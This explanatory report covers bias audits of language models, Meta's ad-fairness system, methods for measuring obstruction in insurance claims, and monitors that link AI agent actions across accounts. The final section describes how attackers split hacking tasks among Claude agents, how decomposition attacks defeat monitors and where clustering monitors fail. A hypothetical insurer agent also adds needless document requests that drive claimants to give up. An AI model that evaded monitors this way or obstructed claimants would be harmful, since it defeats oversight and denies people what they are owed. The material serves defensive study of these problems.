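Researchers have long tested people for discrimination by sending out pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name. In the best-known study, from 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan found that employers called back applicants with names common among white Americans 50% more often than those with names common among Black Americans. A researcher can run the same test on a language model thousands of times, because each run starts with no record of the earlier ones.

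Gao, Jiang and Yan (*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, 2026) gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of fictitious candidates for real entry-level jobs. The candidates in each pair differed only in name, with one name associated with white Americans and the other with Black Americans. The model answered "yes" or "no" to offering each candidate a phone interview. GPT-3.5, from 2023, gave different answers in 1,396 pairs. It chose only the white-named candidate in 953 and only the Black-named candidate in 443, a net advantage of 2.12 percentage points for white names. A field experiment with 108 large US employers had found a gap of 1.6 points.

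None of the 13 models from 2024 or later favoured white names to a statistically significant degree. Nine significantly favoured Black names, by up to 3 points, though two of those results were no longer significant after a correction for testing many models. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender. Gao and colleagues tested only one older model, so they can't show when or why the direction changed. An operator could alter its disparities by switching to a new model without changing any rule, so it should repeat the measurement after every upgrade.

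*AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on a total of 7,909 decisions in hiring, lending and medical triage. Each profile appeared under six names that signalled combinations of race and gender. The names made a consistent difference in four combinations of hiring task and model setting, and profiles with white men's names scored lowest in each. The effects were small, at 0.16 to 0.31 times the standard deviation of repeated answers to the same prompt.

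An earlier draft of that work reported a substantial disparity that turned out to be a measurement error. The draft compared the gap between the highest and lowest of six groups' scores with the gap between two repeated runs. Six random numbers will usually be more spread out than two, so this method gives a ratio of about 2.25 even when there is no bias, and the draft's ratio was about 2.4. An insurer comparing six ethnic groups would make the same mistake if it judged the widest gap by the variation it expects between two groups.

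*AgentFairBench* also records how often a model asks for more information before deciding, which is the closest measure in these audits to the insurer's second requests. However, the model never receives the information, and every decision is a single call to the model. Morla and colleagues acknowledge that none of their test conditions runs a real multi-step process. They also cite a simulation by Madigan and co-authors in which several agents scoring credit together produced a bias that could not be traced to any single agent.

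The results of such audits depend a good deal on their design. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a study by Vohra and Ravikiran of hiring, lending and triage, in which none of 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction. Whether the model rated applicants or ranked them made about as much difference as the names did. Tonneau and colleagues used 14.8 million prompts to compare different ways of signalling the same group, and found that the choice of signal could change the size or even the direction of the bias.

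Averages can also hide a disparity. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes an audit of more than 360,000 résumés in which leading models gave lower scores to Black men and higher scores to Black women. An analyst who compared only Black with white candidates could have missed much of this, because the two effects partly cancel out.

Audits in other areas use similar pairs:

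- **Lending.** *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) asked models to set mortgage interest rates for applicants who differed only in a stated race. Gaps were larger with a simple prompt than with a detailed one. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) used 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications with different names but the same income, credit score and loan.
- **Housing.** *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* (2026) cites an earlier audit in which GPT-4 steered home seekers of different races towards different areas. When nobody mentioned race, its suggestions were closest to those it gave white users.
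- **Negotiation.** *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (2026) tested four families of models on advice to job candidates. It held their qualifications constant and varied gender, first through candidates' own descriptions of themselves and then, in 80,000 further queries, through names.

Changing only the name on a claim shows whether a model responds to the name, but it can miss rules that affect one group more than another. Suppose the agent asks for an extra estimate whenever a roof is more than 20 years old, and members of group B tend to own older houses. The agent would treat the two claims in each matched pair identically and still send group B more letters. The insurer has to run the name test and also compare the rates in its real claims, since an agent can pass either check and fail the other.

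Having a person approve each letter may not help much. *Linguistic Triggers* also describes an experiment with 528 people, in which those who screened résumés alongside a biased AI followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time.

### A deployed control: Meta's housing advertisements

Meta's Variance Reduction System is one of the few systems that continuously measure a disparity and try to correct it. In 2022 the US Justice Department alleged that Facebook's software showed housing ads to a different mix of people than advertisers had chosen. The Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) records that Meta denied any wrongdoing. The company paid a penalty of $115,054, then the legal maximum, and agreed to build the system.

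The system compares two shares. The eligible ratio is a group's share of all the advertisements that the eligible audience saw in the past 30 days. The delivery ratio is the group's share of the times that people saw this particular advertisement. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula for the variance:

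$$V = \frac{1}{2}\sum_g \left|\text{eligible}_g - \text{delivery}_g\right|.$$

If men and women each have an eligible ratio of 50%, but 40% of the showings go to men and 60% to women, $V$ is 10%. Meta would have to move a tenth of the showings from women to men to match the target. When the split differs from the target, the system raises or lowers its bids in the automatic auctions that decide who sees the advertisement. Meta takes sex from users' profiles and estimates race by BISG.

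The settlement set targets for the share of housing advertisements that had to stay below a given variance. *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), by the outside reviewer, Guidehouse, gives these May to August 2024 results for advertisements shown more than 1,000 times.

| Variance limit | Target share of advertisements | Achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
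| Estimated race, 10% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target. Guidehouse recalculated the figures from totals that Meta supplied, so it tested the arithmetic more strongly than the underlying data. Using artificial data, it also found that the results were sensitive to the probability at which BISG assigns someone to a group, but it considered Meta's threshold of 50% reasonable.

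Imana and colleagues tested the system independently by buying 36 pairs of identical advertisements and declaring only one in each pair to be about housing, which switches the system on. In the 18 pairs used to measure race, the racial variance always exceeded 10% without the system. With the system on, it was below 10% in all 18 pairs and below 5% in 15. They had to estimate the eligible ratio from the advertisements that ran with the system on, so the comparison assumes that the system was roughly meeting its target. The evidence that the system made delivery more uniform is therefore stronger than the evidence that it reached the right mix.

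On average, the system also reduced advertisements' reach by 9.8% and raised the cost of reaching each person by 12%. In four of six tests with an advertisement for a hair product, fewer people in both groups saw it. The formula permits this levelling down. The insurer could likewise close its gap by sending 480 more second requests to group A, which would bring both groups to 26% without helping anyone in either group.

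The measure has other loopholes. An advertisement shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman has no variance by gender, because the formula counts showings instead of people. Every advertisement also counts equally towards the target, however many people see it. In a sample of about 33,000 political advertisements, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all showings. If housing advertisements are similar, Meta could meet the 81% target for race while leaving most showings uncorrected. Imana and colleagues don't show that Meta did this. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, adds that the system ignores disability, national origin and combinations such as race with gender.

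Meta announced in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) that it had extended the system to job and credit advertisements, which the settlement did not require. The system seems to have had less effect on these advertisements. Imana and colleagues ran the hair-product advertisement under each label. Black users made up 60% to 65% of its audience without the system, about 43% to 44% under the housing label, and 55% to 60% under the job and credit labels.

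According to the Justice Department, court oversight of the system was due to run until June 27, 2026. *Into the Unknown*, published in May 2026, describes the system as still in operation. Meta's page about the system, as archived in July 2026, had no updates after December 2023, and the company does not appear to have announced whether it would keep the system running after court oversight ended.

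## How is obstruction measured when every delay is permitted?

Analysts measure obstruction by following people from when they ask for something until they receive it, are refused or give up. They need many claim files, including those of people who gave up. The methods come mainly from research on public services and from medical statistics. The real cases below involve human staff and simpler software, not AI agents.

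The legal scholar Sunstein defines sludge as excessive or unjustified friction, so counting forms and waits can't settle whether a process contains any. In *Sludge and Ordeals*, he accepts that paperwork can protect privacy, direct benefits to the people who most need them and give officials useful information. He thinks these justifications are usually weaker in practice than in principle, and wants institutions to weigh each burden against its benefits.

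Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan, who study public administration, use the related term "administrative burden" and divide it into learning, compliance and psychological costs. A claimant has to find out what kind of estimate the insurer wants, pay a contractor to write it, and live with the worry that the claim will fail. The insurer's records will contain the estimate but probably little about the learning and psychological costs.

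### Finding where people stop

In a sludge audit, an analyst lists every step of a process, the documents each step requires and the time it takes. The analyst then counts how many people reach each step and how many go no further. The table shows an invented audit of the insurer's large claims.

| Step | What the claimant does | Longest wait for a reply | Claimants who reach it | Claimants who stop there |
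|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report | Completes a form | 15 days | 2,050 | 10 (0.5%) |
| First request | Sends photographs and receipts | 15 days | 2,040 | 40 (2%) |
| Second request | Pays for a contractor's estimate | 15 days | 1,200 | 60 (5%) |
| Offer | Accepts or disputes it | 15 days | 1,940 | 10 (0.5%) |

More people drop out at the second request than at any other step, although 800 claimants skip it. An auditor would start there and also check whether those who drop out are disproportionately old, ill or from one ethnic group.

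*Dark patterns and sludge audits* (Mills, 2023) used two sludge audits to review 14 large online services. A researcher who goes through a process as a customer can count the steps and time the waits, as analysts did with Amazon Prime's cancellation process. The data in the last two columns of the table has to come from the operator.

Suppose a claimant asks the insurer's agent about a late payment. The agent passes the question to the repair department, which passes it to accounts, which sends it back to the agent. Each transfer may be correct, so the auditor should separately count how many matters return undecided to an agent or department that has already handled them. Companies with automated customer service often track a "containment rate", the share of conversations that end without a human taking over. This measure can't detect obstruction, because a customer who gives up counts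 the same as one whose problem the software solved.

### Delay when some claims are unfinished

The 15-day limit restarts with each reply, so a better measure of delay is the time from the first report to the payment, including any time the claimant spends finding documents.

Some claims will still be open when the analyst looks at the data. Leaving them out makes the insurer seem faster than it is, because the slowest claims are the most likely to be unfinished. Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, and they solve it with a survival curve. The usual estimate of the share of claims still unpaid at time $t$ is

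$$\hat{S}(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right),$$

where $n_i$ is the number of claims open at the start of period $i$ and $d_i$ is the number that the insurer pays during it. A recent claim counts for as long as the analyst has been able to follow it and then leaves the calculation. In this example, such claims leave at the end of a period.

| Days since the report | Open at the start | Paid | Too recent to follow further | Estimated share still unpaid at the end |
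|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–30 | 1,000 | 500 | 100 | 50% |
| 31–60 | 400 | 200 | 100 | 25% |
| 61–90 | 100 | 25 | 75 | 19% |

Of the 725 paid claims, 97% took 60 days or less, but the survival curve, which also includes unpaid claims, estimates that only 75% of all claims are paid in that time.

Treating abandoned claims like claims that are too recent would be a mistake, because the formula would then assume that the people who gave up were as likely to be paid later as everyone else. Suppose that the insurer pays 50 of 100 claims in the first month. At the start of the second month 20 claimants give up, and the insurer then pays 15 of the remaining 30. The formula would put the share paid at 75%, although the insurer has paid only 65 of the 100 claims.

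Recording an abandoned claim as "closed" is even worse, because the average time to closure may fall as more people give up. The analyst should instead report the separate shares of paid, refused, abandoned and open claims. This requires a definition of abandonment, such as 60 days without a reply from the claimant. A shorter limit would catch the problem sooner but would count more people who are just slow to reply.

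### What a second request costs

Suppose the agent makes a second request on 20% of the 2,000 large claims whose owners have answered the first, then raises that rate to 60% the next year. In both years, 5% of the people who get a second request give up.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Second requests | 400 | 1,200 |
| Document requests per claim | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Claimants who gave up after a second request | 20 | 60 |
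| As a share of those who received one | 5% | 5% |
| As a share of all 2,000 | 1% | 3% |

The change produces 40 more abandoned claims. If the insurer had already paid part of each one and still owed an average of $8,000, it keeps $320,000 without breaking a rule.

An insurer that tracked only claimants who received a second request would see a steady 5% abandon their claims and conclude that nothing had changed. To see that abandonment has tripled, it has to divide the number of abandoned claims by all claims, including those that never received a second request. It should also check its small claims, because if second requests on those stayed at 20%, a general effort to improve paperwork would not explain the increase.

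The agent might still have a good reason, such as a wave of inflated estimates after a storm, and some of the 40 people may have dropped claims that were false. To find out, the insurer could record how often the extra document changes the payment. Suppose it did so in 120 cases in the first year and 132 in the second. The 800 additional letters then corrected 12 payments and led 40 people to give up, which would be hard to defend. The insurer could also call a sample of the people who stopped replying and ask why.

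### What successful appeals reveal

Obstruction can also take the form of wrongful refusals that people have to fight. An obvious measure is the share of refusals that people overturn, but this is hard to interpret when few people appeal.

In Medicare Advantage, private insurers provide the coverage that Americans aged 65 and over would otherwise get from the federal Medicare programme. These insurers often require prior authorization, meaning they must approve a treatment before they will pay for it. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New*, cites figures showing that they refused 3.2 million requests in 2023. Patients appealed about 12% of the refusals and won more than 80% of those appeals.

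Let $a$ be the share of refusals that people appeal and $v$ the share of appeals that succeed. If every successful appeal means that the refusal was wrong, the share of all refusals that were wrong lies between

$$av \quad \text{and} \quad av + (1 - a).$$

The lower figure holds if every refusal that nobody appealed was right, and the upper figure if all of those refusals were wrong. The table applies this method to the 2023 figures, taking the success rate as 80%, and to an allegation about UnitedHealth, the largest of these insurers.

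| | Appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Lowest possible share wrong | Highest possible share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, 2023 | 12% | 80% | 10% | 98% |
| UnitedHealth, as a lawsuit alleges | 0.2% | 90% | 0.2% | 99.98% |

The claim that UnitedHealth's software has a "90% error rate" comes from the success rate in the second row, as Potter explains. That rate covers only the tiny minority of patients who appealed. They may have appealed because their cases were unusually strong, or appealing may have been so difficult that people with equally strong cases gave up. The figures fit either explanation. Some appeals also succeed because the patient supplies a document that the insurer hadn't seen, so a reversal doesn't always mean the original decision was careless.

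A random sample of refusals avoids this problem. According to the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), the health department's inspector general reviewed a sample of Medicare Advantage refusals from 2019 and found that insurers should have approved 13% of the refused requests. That is far below 80%, but across the year it would amount to 84,812 requests. The insurer could likewise have an independent adjuster review 200 randomly chosen refusals, whether or not the claimants had complained.

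Success rates could become even less informative if an insurer learned to predict who will appeal. The insurer could then refuse mainly the people least likely to object, and its record on appeal would look excellent. The Senate staff found that a UnitedHealthcare working group met in December 2022 to explore using machine learning to predict which refusals patients would appeal and which appeals would succeed. This doesn't show that the company used such predictions to decide whom to refuse.

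### Frequency as a legal test

US insurance law treats some conduct differently when it is frequent. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), an organisation of state regulators, wrote a model law on unfair claims settlement that many states have adopted in some form. Its list of unfair practices includes failing to answer letters about claims reasonably promptly. PropertyCasualty360's *Unfair Claim Settlement Practices Act* (2025) explains that an insurer violates the model law if it engages in a listed practice either in flagrant and conscious disregard of the law or "with such frequency to indicate that it is a general business practice". An insurer that habitually replies late therefore violates the model law, even though a single late reply may not.

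The model law doesn't say how many instances make a general business practice, and courts have accepted different kinds of proof. In *Lees v. Middlesex Insurance Co.* (1994), the Connecticut Supreme Court held that evidence about the handling of a single claim was not enough. But in *Dodrill v. Nationwide Mutual Insurance Co.* (1996), West Virginia's highest court allowed several separate violations within one claim to count if they arose from the insurer's habit or policy. State examiners read a sample of claim files and calculate an error rate. The NAIC's handbook for examiners uses a benchmark of 7% for claims handling, so faults in 10 out of 100 files would be a warning sign.

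These methods all count faults, and the agent's second requests contain none, so the measured error rate would be zero. PropertyCasualty360 also lists the practice of having no reasonable rules for handling claims promptly, or failing to follow existing ones. This may be more useful because it concerns the insurer's procedures as a whole. A regulator might argue that a procedure that tripled both second requests and abandonment while correcting only 12 more payments was not reasonable.

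The fines may not deter an insurer that profits from delay. Claims Journal (2011) reported that the model law capped them at $1,000 per violation and $100,000 in total when there were no aggravating circumstances. The insurer in the example kept more than three times the $100,000 cap.

### Refusals in American health insurance

Investigators and courts have obtained unusually detailed records of how health insurers use software to refuse care. This software predicts how much care a patient needs or sorts claims for a doctor's signature, but it doesn't handle a whole case by itself, as an agent would.

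The Senate report, written by the subcommittee's majority staff, draws on more than 280,000 pages of documents from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers. It covers post-acute care, which patients receive in places such as nursing facilities after leaving hospital. Insurers have a strong incentive to refuse this care. In traditional Medicare in 2022, an average stay in a skilled nursing facility cost about $14,650, compared with $1,907 for 30 days of home visits.

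UnitedHealthcare refused 10.9% of prior authorization requests for post-acute care in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022, while it was introducing several kinds of automation. The timing doesn't prove that automation caused the increase. A company committee recorded in its minutes that tests of one automated model led to more refusals, but it attributed this to finding evidence that earlier reviewers had missed. Some insurers had relaxed their requirements during the pandemic, which may have made refusals unusually rare in the earlier years. The Senate staff called the data troubling regardless of whether people or software had made the decisions.

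CVS shows why a refusal rate isn't enough to measure obstruction. Its rate for post-acute care stayed fairly stable, but the number of requests it put through prior authorization rose by 57.5% while its enrolment grew by about 40%, which is roughly 12% more requests per member. As with the insurer's second requests, a steady rate at one step didn't show that more people had to go through it. In a 2022 presentation, CVS said it had "de-prioritized" a plan to reduce prior authorizations because it would lose too much in savings.

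The Senate staff recommended that the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which runs Medicare, collect these figures by type of care and audit insurers whose refusal rates rise notably. This would be a distributional trigger. The breakdown matters because a company's overall rate can hide a problem in one type of care. In 2022, Humana's refusal rate for post-acute care was more than 16 times its overall rate.

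**nH Predict** is a program that estimates how much post-acute care a patient will need by comparing them with similar past patients. In a lawsuit filed in 2023, patients and the families of deceased patients alleged that UnitedHealth used it in place of doctors' judgment. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) summarises their allegation that the company answered each successful appeal with a new refusal until the patient gave up, and approved the few appeals that reached the final stages so that none would get to court.

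UnitedHealth rejects these allegations. The court recorded that the company denies any use of nH Predict. In a statement quoted by the Wisconsin Law Journal (2025), however, the company described the tool as a guide for telling families and care providers what a patient may need. It says its medical directors make the coverage decisions, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025).

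The alleged loop is a good example of an obstructive campaign, because approving an appeal is normally what a patient wants. None of the plaintiffs had completed the four-stage appeals process, which the law usually requires before a lawsuit. The judge excused them because the two alleged practices, taken together, would make it virtually impossible to finish. At that stage he had to assume the allegations were true, so his ruling isn't a finding that they are. An analyst could help settle the matter by using the company's records to count how many refusals each patient received during one illness and measure how soon a new refusal followed a successful appeal.

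Another test could compare the lengths of patients' stays with the projected lengths. Potter reports that naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary behind the program, set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the projected number of days. Patients recover at different speeds, so if stays ended much closer to the projection than at insurers without such a target, the projection was probably influencing decisions.

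Federal Medicare law blocked most of the plaintiffs' claims, but the judge let two claims based on the insurance contract continue. The contract stated that clinical staff and physicians make the coverage decisions. Even if the plaintiffs win, the court may therefore decide only who made those decisions, not whether the appeals process was obstructive.

The case is still at an early stage. In March 2026 a judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over internal records about whether the technology was designed to override doctors' judgment, according to Law360's page on *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. In August the two sides were arguing over whether the company could add a new defence (*Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Leave*, 2026). Magistrate judge Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the plaintiffs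 until December 31, 2026 to ask to sue on behalf of a larger class of patients. The case should be ready for trial in about December 2027. Humana must face some claims in a similar lawsuit in Kentucky (Mealey’s, *Judge: Humana Must Face Some Claims In AI Benefits Processing Case*, 2025).

*How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023) examined internal documents about Cigna's PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") system. The documents showed that the company's doctors used it to refuse more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor refused roughly 60,000 claims in a month.

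A patient who receives one of these refusals sees a letter with a doctor's signature. The average review time is too short for the doctors to have read the files, and former employees confirmed to the reporters that they hadn't. The average doesn't show how many of the refusals were wrong, since software might correctly identify a test that the policy doesn't cover. Somebody would have to review a sample of the files properly to find that out.

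Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023, alleging that it had wrongly refused their claims. In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm" and denies that its decisions on the plaintiffs' claims broke the federal law on employee benefits. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025) let part of the case continue. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, the judge accepted Cigna's argument that three of the plaintiffs lacked standing to allege that PxDx had refused their treatment. People who suspect they are part of a pattern may be unable to show it, because the company holds the records of which system handled each claim.

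By August 2026, two named plaintiffs remained and Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) proposed a March 2027 deadline for the final written arguments on whether the case can cover a larger class of patients. A parallel lawsuit over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

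## How can a monitor link actions spread over sessions and accounts?

A monitor can link actions by their similarity, their timing, or evidence of who is behind them, such as shared payment details. Similarity is the easiest to measure, but it can't show whether two accounts are working together. The main experiments are about attackers who misuse an AI service from outside. An insurer that runs its own agent has an easier task because it already knows whose actions it is monitoring.

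### The 2025 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected the espionage campaign by GTG-1002, the group that split its attacks among separate Claude agents. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the Chinese state sponsored the group, which targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. The agents' tasks included scanning networks for weaknesses and testing passwords, which security firms also do for their clients. The hackers told Claude they worked for such firms.

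The pattern of requests was much more suspicious than the individual tasks. At its peak, the operation made thousands of requests, often several per second, which no human team could match. Anthropic reports that it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. Its investigators then spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as they identified them and using Claude to analyse the data. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes this as stitching together evidence from separate sessions. Anthropic's report does not explain how the accounts were linked to one another.

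The hackers had time to launch their campaign before anyone noticed it. To stop such a campaign early, a monitor would have to link requests as they arrive.

### Clustering requests in real time

Brown and colleagues built a stateful monitor for this purpose. It handles each new request in five steps:

1. A language model reads the request and the conversation so far, and gives them a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
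2. Another model converts the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together.
3. The monitor compares the embedding with the centre of each existing cluster, a group of similar requests from any account. It adds the request to the nearest cluster, or starts a new one if none is close enough.
4. It stores the request with the cluster's other examples, removes duplicates and adds up the highest suspicion scores.
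5. If the request is fairly suspicious by itself, or the cluster's total passes a threshold, a second language model reads the request alongside the most suspicious earlier ones. This model decides whether to allow it.

In symbols, if $e_t$ is the embedding of the new request and $c_j$ is the centre of cluster $j$, the monitor picks the cluster

$$j^\star = \arg\max_j \langle e_t, c_j \rangle,$$

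where the angle brackets stand for a similarity score.

Suppose the monitor reviews any request that scores at least 0.8, and any cluster whose three highest scores add up to more than 1.5. Three accounts send related requests that score 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5. No single request would trigger a review, but the total is 1.6, so a second model reads all three together. The monitor also requires several requests above a minimum score, so that one alarming request can't push a harmless cluster over the threshold.

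The second model is instructed to treat attack steps that recur in different sessions as stronger evidence than steps repeated within one session, and not to refuse a request merely because it mentions software vulnerabilities.

The clusters make the monitor fast enough for live use. With 100,000 earlier transcripts in 500 clusters, for example, the monitor would make 500 comparisons per new request instead of 100,000. The second model is slow, but it processes only a small share of requests, and the added delay was negligible for about 99% of traffic.

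### How many campaigns it caught

To test the monitor, Brown and colleagues wrote software that splits hacking exercises among several agents, each with a fresh conversation. They mixed 50 of these attacks into recordings of coding agents and web chats, and repeated the test five times with different harmless traffic. They used GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, for all the judgments. They compared the results with those of a standard monitor that uses the same model but reads only one agent's conversation.

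| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Clustering | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Clustering | 65.8% | 1.47% |

The ranges cover several settings of the clustering monitor. At a more sensitive setting, with 100 harmless conversations per harmful one, it caught 85% of campaigns and refused something in 4.3% of harmless conversations. The standard monitor disrupted 9% of harmless conversations to catch the same share of campaigns. The clustering monitor also caught attacks about 30% earlier.

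These figures are somewhat generous. A campaign counts as caught if the monitor refuses any harmful request in it, even if the attacker has already done much of the work. The tests also include little harmless traffic compared with a real service. In one of the larger mixtures, with 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 harmless ones, a false positive rate of 1.47% disrupts about 400 harmless conversations. Brown and colleagues report that the clustering monitor's advantage shrinks as harmless traffic grows very large.

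Brown and colleagues also had six people attack successive versions of the monitor for two months, with full access to its scores and clusters. The attacks exposed two weaknesses. Parts of one attack could end up in neighbouring clusters, which delayed the review, and ambiguous examples could stay in memory too long and cause false alarms. The final version looks at several related clusters and keeps tighter control of what it stores. It also helped against people who repeatedly try to talk a model out of its safety rules, because they tend to reuse the same approach in new sessions. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that a determined attacker can still hide evidence and complete part of a task.

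All the attacks in these experiments were cyberattacks, and the standard monitor caught more than half of them from single conversations. The insurer's valid second requests would raise no suspicion for the clustering monitor to add up, so it would never pass them to the second model to be read together.

### Why the requests may not be enough

Suppose three accounts each ask an AI service for a different piece of ordinary computer code. One group might control all three accounts and combine the pieces into something harmful, or the accounts might belong to three strangers working on unrelated projects. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that if the wording, timing and account details are the same in both cases, no monitor can use the service's records to tell which is happening.

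A monitor's decisions depend only on what the service can observe, and perhaps on some random numbers of its own. Since the service observes the same things in both situations, the monitor must make the same decisions in both. If it allows the requests, it helps the group in one situation, and if it refuses any of them, it turns away a stranger who has done nothing wrong in the other.

A more capable model would not help, because anything it computes from $O$, such as an embedding, a summary or a suspicion score, would be the same in both situations. Distinguishing them requires information that the requests and account records don't contain.

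Sun and colleagues also work out what protection costs when ordinary users want the same pieces as the attacker and nothing visible separates them. To stop an attack, the service has to refuse everyone who asks for at least one of the necessary pieces. Let $D$ be the number of harmless requests it would have to refuse to stop every attack, and let $B$ be the number it is willing to refuse. If attackers get only one try, the lowest success rate to which the service can hold them is

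$$\max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{B}{D}\right).$$

The test data contain 91 harmful tasks and 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces of code. For these data $D$ is 1,998, so stopping every attack would require refusing 17.5% of the harmless requests. If a service refused only 1%, or about 114 requests, attacks would still succeed 94% of the time.

They then tested eight practical monitors. Each was allowed to refuse at most 1% of the harmless requests for the same pieces and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. In the main test, the best monitor that stayed within these limits let 97.6% of attacks through.

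Five of the eight monitors that Sun and colleagues tested were very good at recognising requests for a piece of a harmful task, with an AUC of about 0.97 to 0.99, so poor understanding of the requests was not the main problem. But when the monitors had to separate an attacker's request from an ordinary user's request for the same piece, the AUC fell to between 0.49 and 0.54, where 0.5 is guessing. Some monitors had at first seemed to do much better, but they were responding to a phrase that the researchers' software had added to every harmless request. A hypothetical monitor that knew who would combine the answers could stop every attack without refusing any harmless request.

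One of the eight monitors adapted the clustering design, and it stopped nothing. This is consistent with the earlier results, because the attacks in those experiments often contained something suspicious that clustering could group together, while Sun and colleagues kept only tasks in which a service should allow each piece by itself.

The proof shows that records can be ambiguous, but not how often they are. Real attackers may reuse wording, work at odd hours or log in from the same place, and a monitor can use these habits to link their activity. The experiments can't show how common such habits are, because the programming tasks were synthetic and the researchers chose how to divide the requests among accounts.

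### What other evidence can link accounts

Sun and colleagues list several ways for a service to get around the limit. Some of these give it new information about who is behind a request:

- **Identity and payment.** Two accounts that belong to the same verified person, or that use the same bank card, are probably working together.
- **Reputation.** A long and ordinary history makes it less likely that someone created an account for an attack.
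- **Privacy-preserving credentials.** These let users prove something about themselves, for example that they hold only one account, without revealing who they are.

Other measures limit what an attacker can do with the answers. A service could require users to prove they own a computer system before its agents test that system's security, or it could run risky code only in a sealed environment. Neither measure requires the service to work out which accounts belong together.

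Account history is useful only if new accounts are hard to get. In one scenario that Sun and colleagues studied, ordinary users had established accounts and attackers used new ones. A rule that treated unfamiliar accounts as suspect could stop every attack limited to one attempt while refusing about 0.8% of harmless requests. This advantage disappeared when attackers could try again.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how its staff use metadata (information about an account or connection, not its content) to trace groups of accounts to one organisation. When Anthropic sees signs of abuse, it can require users to verify their identity, and it bans those who fail. In one case, it attributed nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, whom it accuses of collecting Claude's answers to train rival models.

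Even good evidence about accounts can mislead, because more than one person may use an account. Anthropic found that some of the accounts in that case also carried requests from two other companies. In another case, a reseller used one account to pass on messages from more than a dozen unrelated customers, one of whom was drafting a grant application for research on a family of viruses that includes smallpox. A monitor that treated the account as one campaign would have tied the other customers to that research.

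Sometimes a monitor lacks evidence about the product rather than the accounts. Anthropic also describes a China-based studio that used Claude to play more than 4,700 fictional people on a network of over 20 dating apps. The studio advertised the service as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, the characters talked with at least 25,000 users, who had to buy credits to keep chatting after using up an allowance.

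Its instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary role-play app, and Anthropic found that the deception and the money-making were "not visible from inside any exchange". An honest app for talking to fictional characters could have produced much the same conversations. Linking the conversations would have revealed the scale of the operation, but to recognize the deception, an investigator also had to know what the studio had told its customers.

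### Looking for patterns without a suspicion score

A monitor that adds up suspicion can't find a campaign made of blameless requests. Anthropic has another tool, Clio, that looks for similar conversations whether or not any of them seems suspicious. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, explain that it works on a large batch of conversations:

1. Claude answers a question about each conversation, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out private details.
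2. The software converts the answers into embeddings and groups similar ones.
3. It discards groups that contain too few conversations or accounts.
4. Claude writes a title and a short summary for each remaining group.
5. Claude checks the summaries and removes any group whose summary contains private information.

Analysts then browse the summaries and can sort them by features such as language or conversation length. In a test with 19,476 synthetic conversations, Clio recovered the true mix of topics with 94% accuracy. The method costs about $49 per 100,000 conversations.

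Clio has found at least one real campaign of individually permitted requests. It revealed a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were part of a coordinated effort to produce spam, which the rules forbid, and removed them.

The staff's investigation was essential because many unrelated people might ask for keywords on a popular topic. Tamkin and colleagues say that Anthropic does not automatically act against everyone in a suspicious group, because some may be innocent.

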